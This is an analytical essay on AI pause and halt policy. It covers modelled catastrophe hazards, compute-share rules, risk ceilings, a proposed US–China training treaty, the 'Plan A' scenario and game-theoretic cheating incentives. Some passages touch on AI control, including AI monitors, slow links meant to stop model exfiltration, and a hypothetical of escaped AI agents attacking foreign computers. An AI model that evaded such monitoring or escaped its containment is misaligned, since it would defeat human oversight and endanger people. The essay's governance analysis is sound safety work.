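Suppose the monthly hazards in the rest of a development programme add up to 0.30. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − exp(−0.30), or 26 percent. If the current model has a state hazard of 0.005 a month, a one-year pause in which researchers learn nothing raises the total to 0.36 and the chance to 30 percent.

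This example leaves out the catch-up after a pause. In Gan's model, compute keeps growing during a pause, so the laboratory can then pass through the later stages faster and spend less time with the most dangerous AI models. In the main scenario, a one-year pause at the start, from which the laboratory learns nothing, adds 0.028 to the total hazard while the laboratory waits and removes 0.201 afterwards. This lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the laboratory's existing AI model is dangerous by then.

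Counting on this benefit would be unwise, because it exists only if moving twice as fast is at most twice as dangerous per month. The critics who feared an overhang in 2023 would dispute that, and Gan acknowledges that a fast catch-up could add risk if they are right.

Permanent speed limits can also increase risk. If safety research achieved nothing, Gan's version of minimum compute shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The lag on research models would raise it by 16.8 points, because it adds most of its delay near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

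### A risk ceiling and a rival's deadline

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling limits the hazard in every month. The deadline limits how late any level of capability may arrive, so that a foreign rival doesn't overtake the leader. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns so much from their models. Gan therefore allows a delay of 12 months.

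At full speed the scenario lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, with three-quarters of the danger in the last three months. The ceiling on the hazard is 0.049 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, or a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month.

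That is 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve the danger 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling takes about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months (18 plus 12). If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months is too short and no plan can keep both promises.

A six-month deadline would raise the minimum productivity from 57 to 72 percent of Gan's figure, and a two-year deadline would lower it to 41 percent. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is having nine times as much compute as China, not a few months' lead in research. If so, a regulator might be able to allow a longer delay, as long as export controls kept China short of chips.

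### Learning first, then replaying development

Under Gan's main policy, a laboratory puts all its compute into safety research for a year. It then makes the same advances it would have made at full speed, each exactly 12 months later. Compute has quadrupled by then, so 12.5 percent of it can do the capabilities research that would have needed 50 percent a year earlier. The other 87.5 percent still goes to safety.

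Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. This comparison understates the reduction in risk because the 75 percent figure is based on Gan's higher productivity. Versions of the policy that leave some compute for customers reduce this loss.

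| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years | Risk at the assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | None | None | 75 percent |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 69 percent | 100 percent | 13 percent | 2 percent |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share spare compute with customers | 100 percent | 52 percent | 4.1 percent | 8 percent |
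| Learn for 12 months, then return to the usual safety share | 108 percent | 51 percent | 4.7 percent | 9 percent |

The policy would be much harder than the 13 percent suggests. Customers would get nothing for 30 months. The loss looks small because compute and model quality grow so quickly that most of the value comes later, and because Gan assumes that full service resumes as soon as development is complete. Gan also assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate throughout, but a company without customers would have no sales to fund that growth, so the government or very patient investors would have to pay for it.

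In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a milder policy of moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on. Gan finds that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. Capabilities research continues unchanged, so the policy doesn't reduce the lead over a rival, and it adds no danger if the safety research fails. It removes far less risk than a year of learning, but a government could adopt it without first settling how dangerous AI is.

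### Where the numbers come from

The scenario's main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. The project gave its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment.

The estimate of how productive safety research is has an even less direct basis. The project guessed that good regulation could cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated that regulation as a one-year pause and calculated that, to produce the same reduction, each month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. Some of the fall to 8 percent was therefore built into the inputs. If the project had guessed 60 percent instead of 40, the same calculation would give a little over two-fifths of that productivity, too low for any policy to keep both promises.

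The results are less sensitive to the 75 percent starting risk. When the starting risk is lower, Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, so the productivity needed stays the same. If full speed carried a 25 percent risk, learning for a year and putting all spare compute into safety would reduce the risk to less than 2 percent at the lowest tolerable productivity.

The case for learning first also assumes that what researchers learn from today's models will protect people from much stronger ones. If only half of that protection carried over, the policy would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. This is a realistic worry, given Belrose's observation that much of the theoretical work before GPT-3 was of little use for later models.

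If knowledge fades like this and stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, the best time to start a one-year pause moves from the beginning to month nine. But waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent, so starting somewhat too early does little harm in this scenario. Starting very late can make matters worse.

### Fixing the dates or fixing the risk

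Rules on compute shares fix when each level of capability will arrive, but the risk then depends on how productive safety research is. A risk ceiling limits the risk instead, so the length of the delay depends on that productivity. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government whose rival was a year behind would probably abandon the ceiling long before 52 months had passed.

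Gan also compared the rules under ten versions of how safety research might work, setting each rule to use a year of delay.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 15 to 71 points lower |
| One-year pause with the freed compute used for safety | 21 to 68 points lower |
| Lag on research models | Between 12 points higher and 36 points lower |
| Risk ceiling | Between 24 points higher and 74 points lower |

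The AI Futures Project's favourite option therefore has both the best and the worst result. The project wants most of the delay to come late, when more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan finds that this works well if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, or if the danger continues after development ends. Otherwise it mostly gives a dangerous model more time to do harm. Nobody knows whether either condition holds, so the two rules that reliably move compute into safety early look like a better first choice.

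A rule can also change as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider a company that knows at least as much as its regulator but gains more from success than society does or suffers less from failure. People learn about the technology by expanding it, which they can't undo, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows so far, and forbids the company to go further. The limit rises faster or more slowly depending on what people learn.

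Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax or other rule gives society a better worst-case result than the adaptive limit. The worst case covers anything the company might privately know and any skew in its interests that their assumptions allow. Such a company has more reason to hurry than the regulator does. If it stays below the limit anyway, it is probably because it might learn something that would make it regret going further, and society benefits from that caution too. The adaptive limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. This is an advantage over Anthropic's original promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped when it no longer suited the circumstances. The result still holds if waiting also gives researchers time to make the technology safer.

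The theorem supports a kind of rule but doesn't determine how strict it should be, so the regulator still has to judge how likely and how severe the harm would be. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the company can't break the limit, and they leave out competition from rivals, which is the usual reason for not setting a limit.

### Can anyone measure the risk?

No regulator could use experience to check whether a monthly risk cap was being met. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would take nearly 25 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk was below 1 percent a month.

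Assessors would therefore have to rely on judgement, and informed people disagree enormously. The AI Futures Project's estimate is 75 percent, while the 2022 forecasting tournament's was 0.4 percent. The estimates cover different events and periods, but that explains only part of the gap. The project would average several assessors' estimates to produce a number that a government could enforce. But if the average was ten times too low, a 1 percent cap would permit a risk of 10 percent a month.

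Even an accurate monthly cap controls total risk poorly. Gan calculates that an industry could stay under the scenario's ceiling for 30 months and still have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The risk under the learning policy is much lower only because the hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on the total hazard over the whole period would prevent risk from building up this way, but assessors would find the total just as hard to estimate as the monthly hazard.

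The productivity of safety research may be easier to study. Researchers can already measure whether a method makes a model lie less often in tests, although nobody can convert that into a percentage of catastrophe risk. They could also develop a method on one model and test it on the next, more capable one, to see how much of the benefit remains, which is one of the things Gan's results depend on most. Companies could begin such tests now, without an agreement to slow down.

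Compute is easier to measure than either, which is a good reason to write the law in terms of it. A government could start with verified accounts and a minimum share for safety research, then use the assessors' estimates to decide when to tighten the cap on capabilities research. If an assessor made a mistake, the cap would be somewhat too loose or too strict, and the government could correct it at the next review.

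## An international halt on superintelligence

If only American companies slowed down, China might catch up in about a year, so a law that binds only those companies can't delay superintelligence for long. A delay of many years would require China, and eventually every other country able to build advanced AI, to stop as well.

### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. More than 15,000 people signed on the first day. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early signatories as different as the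 AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

The Statement describes a halt rather than a pause, because it sets conditions for lifting the halt instead of an end date. People could keep using existing models, and developers could build AI for particular jobs in medicine or energy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, says it is not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it a global ban. Until someone knows how to meet the safety condition, requiring it has the same effect as a ban.

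The signatories give no way to measure either condition, and don't specify which scientists would have to agree or how the public would give its consent. In the institute's own poll, 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, but most of the people at risk live outside the United States. A forbidden project would also be hard to identify, because the institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and a developer may not know whether a model can do that until after training it.

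### A treaty that limits training

Inspectors need something they can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, and have drafted a treaty with limits based on this count.

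| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| New model, over 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of an older model, over 10²³ operations | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions |

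The top limit is below the amount of computation used to train frontier models in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, into facilities open to inspection. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors would monitor chip use through cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared jobs. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

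Small clusters would be the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to be able to find data centres with 10,000 chips, but aren't sure about those with 1,000. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the prohibited level of training compute in less than 12 days. Governments would therefore also need sales records, informants and surprise inspections.

The most controversial part of the treaty is a ban on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. Better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in just over four years, and training it would no longer require permission. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think this ban could be enforced because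 only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Most present uses would remain legal. People could run existing models, hobbyists could train small ones, and a technical body could authorise larger training runs for self-driving cars, medical technology or safety tests. But Scher and colleagues warn that once existing models could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, limits on training would no longer be enough, and governments would also have to control how people ran the models. That point looks much closer than in 2025, now that AI leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. A treaty signed today might have to restrict present uses more than the draft does.

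Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and governments would also need time to deal with misuse, unemployment and concentrated power. They recommend preparing for a halt that could last decades, which leaders could end early if the problems turned out to be easier. They would want alignment researchers to have a years-long record of success and to broadly agree on methods that work for superintelligence. They doubt that AI could do this research during a short pause, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to rely on.

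### Plan A: slower, but still growing

The AI Futures Project is more willing to rely on AI for alignment research. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do rather than what it expects them to do. Under the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They trace existing chips, move them into data centres that both can audit, and set a common ceiling on AI capabilities, which they raise together. In 2035 they pause development once AI matches the best human experts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains that these systems would work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Other AI systems would monitor them, and outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

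In the project's scenario, the economy would grow faster than any in history, and everyone would receive a dividend from the proceeds. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that growth reaches about 85 percent by 2032–33 in the scenario, and that only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37. That growth is far above Furman's forecast of 2.5 percent productivity growth. The figures are most useful as an argument that anyone who fears superintelligence within a few years should also expect somewhat weaker AI to be enormously valuable. If AI improves much more slowly than the project expects, both the danger and the abundance will come later.

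| | Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | Banned | Allowed up to a rising ceiling |
| Research on more capable AI | Banned | Slowed, but published |
| AI's role in solving alignment | Small | Central |
| When it ends | When safety conditions are met, perhaps after decades | Around 2040, or later if alignment remains unsolved |

Publishing research would make it harder for a company or country to hide dangerous work. When the project announced the plan, a commenter objected that publishing could also spread a method so efficient that people could build superintelligence without a large data centre. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He was open to stricter rules if politicians would support them. Another commenter pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such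 a method, each could use it in secret.

Plan A would still be very dangerous. Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments carried it out. The authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

### When states would choose to stop

Critics of a halt often argue that no country would agree to one, because each would gain by racing while the other stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the choice as a game between two states. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute. In the model, a state that races is more likely to win, but a win carries a 15 percent chance of losing control, a risk that a state does not take if it pauses.

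Let P be a state's chance of winning, r its chance of losing control if it wins, and q the same chance for its rival. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth nothing, and loss of control costs both states C. A state's average result is

P × (1 − r − r × C) − (1 − P) × q × C

Suppose the states are equally capable, so each has a 50 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. Under one of the paper's settings, a state that races alone wins 82 percent of the time. The formula then gives these results for one state.

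| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

If losing control is only as bad as winning is good, each state races, and both end up worse off than if they had paused. Once losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, each state prefers to pause as long as the other does. Above about 8.9 times, a state would pause even if its rival kept racing. Verification matters most between these two thresholds, because each state wants to stop but fears being the only one to do so. Grace's game from 2022 had a similar middle range.

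When the cost is high, a mutual halt is easier to reach if one state is clearly ahead. If that state has a 90 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, both will pause once the cost exceeds about 3.7. Between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses but the weaker state races to overtake it. Sharing the benefits also helps. If the loser gets 30 percent of what the winner gets, the two thresholds for equal rivals fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9.

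The game may make pausing look better than it is. In the game, if both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, with a superintelligence that is perfectly safe. A real halt might last for decades without anyone finding a way to build superintelligence safely, and it would then be worth less than 0.50. The game also has only two states, and each chooses only once.

Leaders' beliefs about the cost matter more than the actual cost. Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium now but that concern is rising, citing opinion polls, new government safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall. Even so, the game is a good answer to the claim that racing is always in a country's interest.

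### Why an agreement weakens with time

A halt that both countries wanted at first could still fail later. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind the leader gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

But compute keeps growing while both countries pause. If the follower cheats after complying for a year, it can catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years it needs only 5.7 months. The leader is still just as far ahead, but has less time to discover the cheating and restart.

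Gan asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country. Cheating is worth 3.2 if others discover it too late, but 1.0 if they discover it in time and the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, inspectors need a higher chance of discovery each month.

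| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time | Monthly chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.1 percent |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4 percent |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.3 percent |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.5 percent |

Monitoring costs money, and in this example neither country would pay for more than a 5.4 percent monthly chance of detecting cheating. Their agreement therefore stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months. With monitoring at its original cost, requiring both countries to do the same safety research would extend it from 18.9 months to 25.5. Even while the agreement lasts, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

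In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 27 percent after a 12-month mutual pause and 6.7 percent after a 24-month one. But in the main example the agreement would break down before 24 months, so reaching 6.7 percent would require cheaper monitoring or another improvement in the terms.

It also depends on several assumptions:

- Both countries comply and continue safety research throughout the pause.
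- The inputs from Gan's comparison of domestic rules are right, including compute that doubles every six months, 18 months of development at full speed and a 75 percent risk without a foreign rival. If development takes 36 months instead, the risk after a two-year pause is 26 percent.
- The first country to finish this development removes the danger from the other country's AI. If the other country carries on to the end instead, the risk is 99 percent with a race and 79 percent with the two-year pause.

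The last assumption matters most, because without it a two-year pause leaves most of the danger in place. The values assigned to complying and cheating are also invented, so 18.9 months is an illustration, not a forecast. The finding that growing compute shortens the time to respond is more reliable than any of the dates.

That finding is awkward for Plan A, whose pause lasts five years. Plan A also calls for other countries to catch up with the leader, to stop one company or country from gaining too much power. In Gan's model, rivals that are closer in computing power have less time to respond. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up 4.4 months from the start, and the agreement in the example would never be worthwhile.

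Kokotajlo wants governments to destroy any data centres built after the deal if it collapses. This would deal with the overhang of unused compute, but a cheating government would have good reason to protect its own data centres. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow a limit on chip production from the start. If compute didn't grow, the response time in Gan's model wouldn't shrink, but Plan A would lose much of the growth that makes it attractive.

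### Could a country cheat?

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to achieve an explosive acceleration in AI. A rough calculation supports this. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, the hidden project would run at about 12 percent of full speed, so Gan's 18 months of progress would take at least 12 years. The project would need less time if it stole the expert-level models that Plan A allows.

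Inspecting chips would work much the same way in the United States and China, but China might find it easier to hide a forbidden research programme, because whistleblowers take far greater risks under an authoritarian government. The United States would also give up its lead and might expose secrets to Chinese inspectors, as Scher and colleagues admit. They propose more automated checks at sensitive sites, which would protect some secrets but wouldn't reveal what researchers were doing elsewhere. The difficulty of monitoring research is a good reason to rely mainly on limits on compute, though Scher and colleagues are right that these limits would weaken if research continued.

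### Who would control the controllers?

The treaty would give its two founding members, the United States and China, a veto over the technical body that enforces it. That body could inspect data centres and monitor chip factories, and the countries might be able to disable chips remotely. Governments would interview AI researchers and track their work. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips, and one that tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions or stronger action to disrupt its project.

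Scher and colleagues reply that the present course would concentrate power even more, because one to ten people at a private company might control the first superintelligence. This argument is convincing if superintelligence is close and somebody could control it. If it is decades away, the world would accept the surveillance long before it faced the danger. Governments could reduce the risk of abuse by giving inspectors narrow powers, publishing their findings and letting more countries share in decisions.

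### The benefits lost, and a halt that never ends

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. Whether that risk would justify a halt lasting decades depends on whose interests count. About 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all those deaths, as Bostrom assumes, and if only people alive today matter, waiting could be worthwhile for at most about 13 years, even if it removed the whole 10 percent risk. By then, 10 percent of those people would have died anyway. Justifying a longer halt would require a higher estimate of the danger or some concern for future generations.

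The exceptions for medical AI make this tradeoff less severe, since researchers might still find many of the same cures. Plan A would keep more of the benefits because it allows much stronger general models, but it would also carry more risk.

A halt could also continue after it had stopped being useful. Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could veto a higher training limit, and people who benefited from the restrictions might never agree that AI was safe enough. A fixed end date would prevent this, but development might then resume before anyone knew how to control superintelligence. It would be better for the treaty to expire unless both countries renewed it every few years after a public review of the evidence. But either country could then end it by refusing to renew it, even if the danger remained.

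History suggests that a halt is more likely to end too early. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. This is one reason Plan A proposes using the time quickly instead of waiting 50 years.

### Talks between the United States and China

AI was at the top of the agenda before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 (Atlantic Council, 2026, *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, but made no major breakthroughs (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House announced that the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence"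 (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but the change in terminology does not commit either country to limiting AI.

The incident channel could still prevent a crisis. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, American officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But it wouldn't let either country check what the other was training. Scher and colleagues would begin with measures to build confidence and share information, and only later move to a full halt, so by that standard the two governments have taken a small first step.

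Dario Amodei would accept a pause only if China joined it. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American AI would also slow Chinese AI, which largely builds on American progress. Gan's model supports going first if the pause is short, since a leader six months ahead can stop for almost 12 months before being overtaken. A much longer pause would be hard to manage without China's participation.

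Neither approach would work for long without better ways to check how chips are used. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the necessary technology would take one to two years to prepare. The two governments could start developing and testing it now, before deciding whether they want a halt.
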